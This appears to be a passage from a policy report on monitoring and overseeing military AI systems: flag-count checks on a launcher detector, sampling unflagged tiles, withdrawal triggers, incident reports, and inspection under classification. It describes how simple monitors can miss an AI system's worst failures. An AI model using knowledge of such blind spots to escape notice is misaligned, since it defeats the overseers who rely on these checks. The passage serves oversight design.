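Counting outputs is easy but can miss the worst failures. In the earlier forest search, the detector raised about 119 flags for every 10,000 tiles, of which 19 were correct. If flags are independent, the count will nearly always stay between about 86 and 152. If the enemy then found a paint that hid every launcher, the count would fall to about 100. That is well within the normal range, so nobody would investigate, even though the detector no longer found any launchers.

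To discover that the detector is missing launchers with new paint, analysts have to look at tiles it didn't flag. If 20 launchers are hidden among roughly 9,900 such tiles, analysts would need to examine about 1,500 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 30 seconds a tile, that would take more than twelve hours. Running the detector on old launcher images is much quicker, but those launchers don't have the new paint, so this tests only whether the software still works.

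Staff can run the same prompts through the drafting model every day to catch unannounced changes by the supplier. They can also open every source cited in a random sample of drafts each week. Frequent updates limit what staff can learn from these checks. If the agency produces 3,000 drafts a month and replaces the model every month, a month without a serious error rules out only serious-error rates above 1 in 1,000, and the count restarts with the next model.

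Incident reports cover what these measures miss. A report should preserve the input, the output, the version and the name of whoever approved the action, so that investigators can rerun the case. Staff should also report near misses, such as when an analyst removes a lorry from the target list at the last minute. People are more likely to report their own mistakes if they don't expect punishment, which is why American pilots can report theirs confidentially to NASA instead of to their regulator. The report then has to reach everyone who uses the same model, unlike the analyst's warning at Minab, which never reached the people choosing targets.

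An agency should decide what would make it withdraw a system before it starts using the system, because the decision becomes harder once people depend on it. The launcher detector might have these triggers:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Snow in more of the images than the tests covered | Mark every flag as untested and run new trials |
| Fewer than 86 or more than 152 flags per 10,000 tiles | An analyst investigates within a day |
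| Two missed launchers among 1,500 unflagged tiles | Stop treating unflagged ground as empty |
| A strike on a civilian vehicle that the detector had flagged | Suspend use for targeting until investigators report |
| An unapproved change of version | Return to the approved version |

The officer on duty should be able to suspend the detector without asking permission. Restoring it should require approval from someone who didn't build it and whose performance rating doesn't depend on its use.

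### Oversight when the evidence is secret

Courts often can't see the evidence they would need to judge a military AI system. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died testing secret equipment. The judges did not read the report, which became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment. People must also show that a secret programme affected them before they can challenge it. In 2013, the court dismissed a case that lawyers, journalists and human rights workers had brought against government surveillance, because they couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications. A lorry driver's family would similarly struggle to prove that a detector had flagged the lorry.

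Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they have to know what to ask for and can't repeat in public what they learn. The Pentagon must notify them when it waives Directive 3000.09, but the January strategy doesn't require similar notice when the Barrier Removal Board waives other requirements. The public knows even less, because the Pentagon doesn't have to submit the inventory of AI uses that other agencies compile, as GAO notes, and has removed its weapons test reports from the web.

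Inspectors with security clearances can check a good deal even if they can't explain the model. They can compare the date of an approval with the date of first use, confirm that the version in use is the one that testers examined, and count waivers that have expired. They could use logs to see how many seconds reviewers spent on each target. They can also rerun a sample of old cases, or plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them.

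The agency could publish a cryptographic hash of an assurance case on the day of approval, so that no one can rewrite the case after an accident without detection. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but an inspector can use it to confirm that the document on file is the original.

Inspectors also need a way to tell the public how much they had to leave out. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms let METR disclose this, and the report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An inspector general could publish a similar table for a classified system, listing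 the kinds of evidence examined without revealing their contents. Readers would still have to trust the inspector's judgment, but they would know how much of the evidence behind it had been withheld.

US law lets the defence secretary cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing sensitive operations or intelligence matters. The inspector general must then notify Congress within 30 days.
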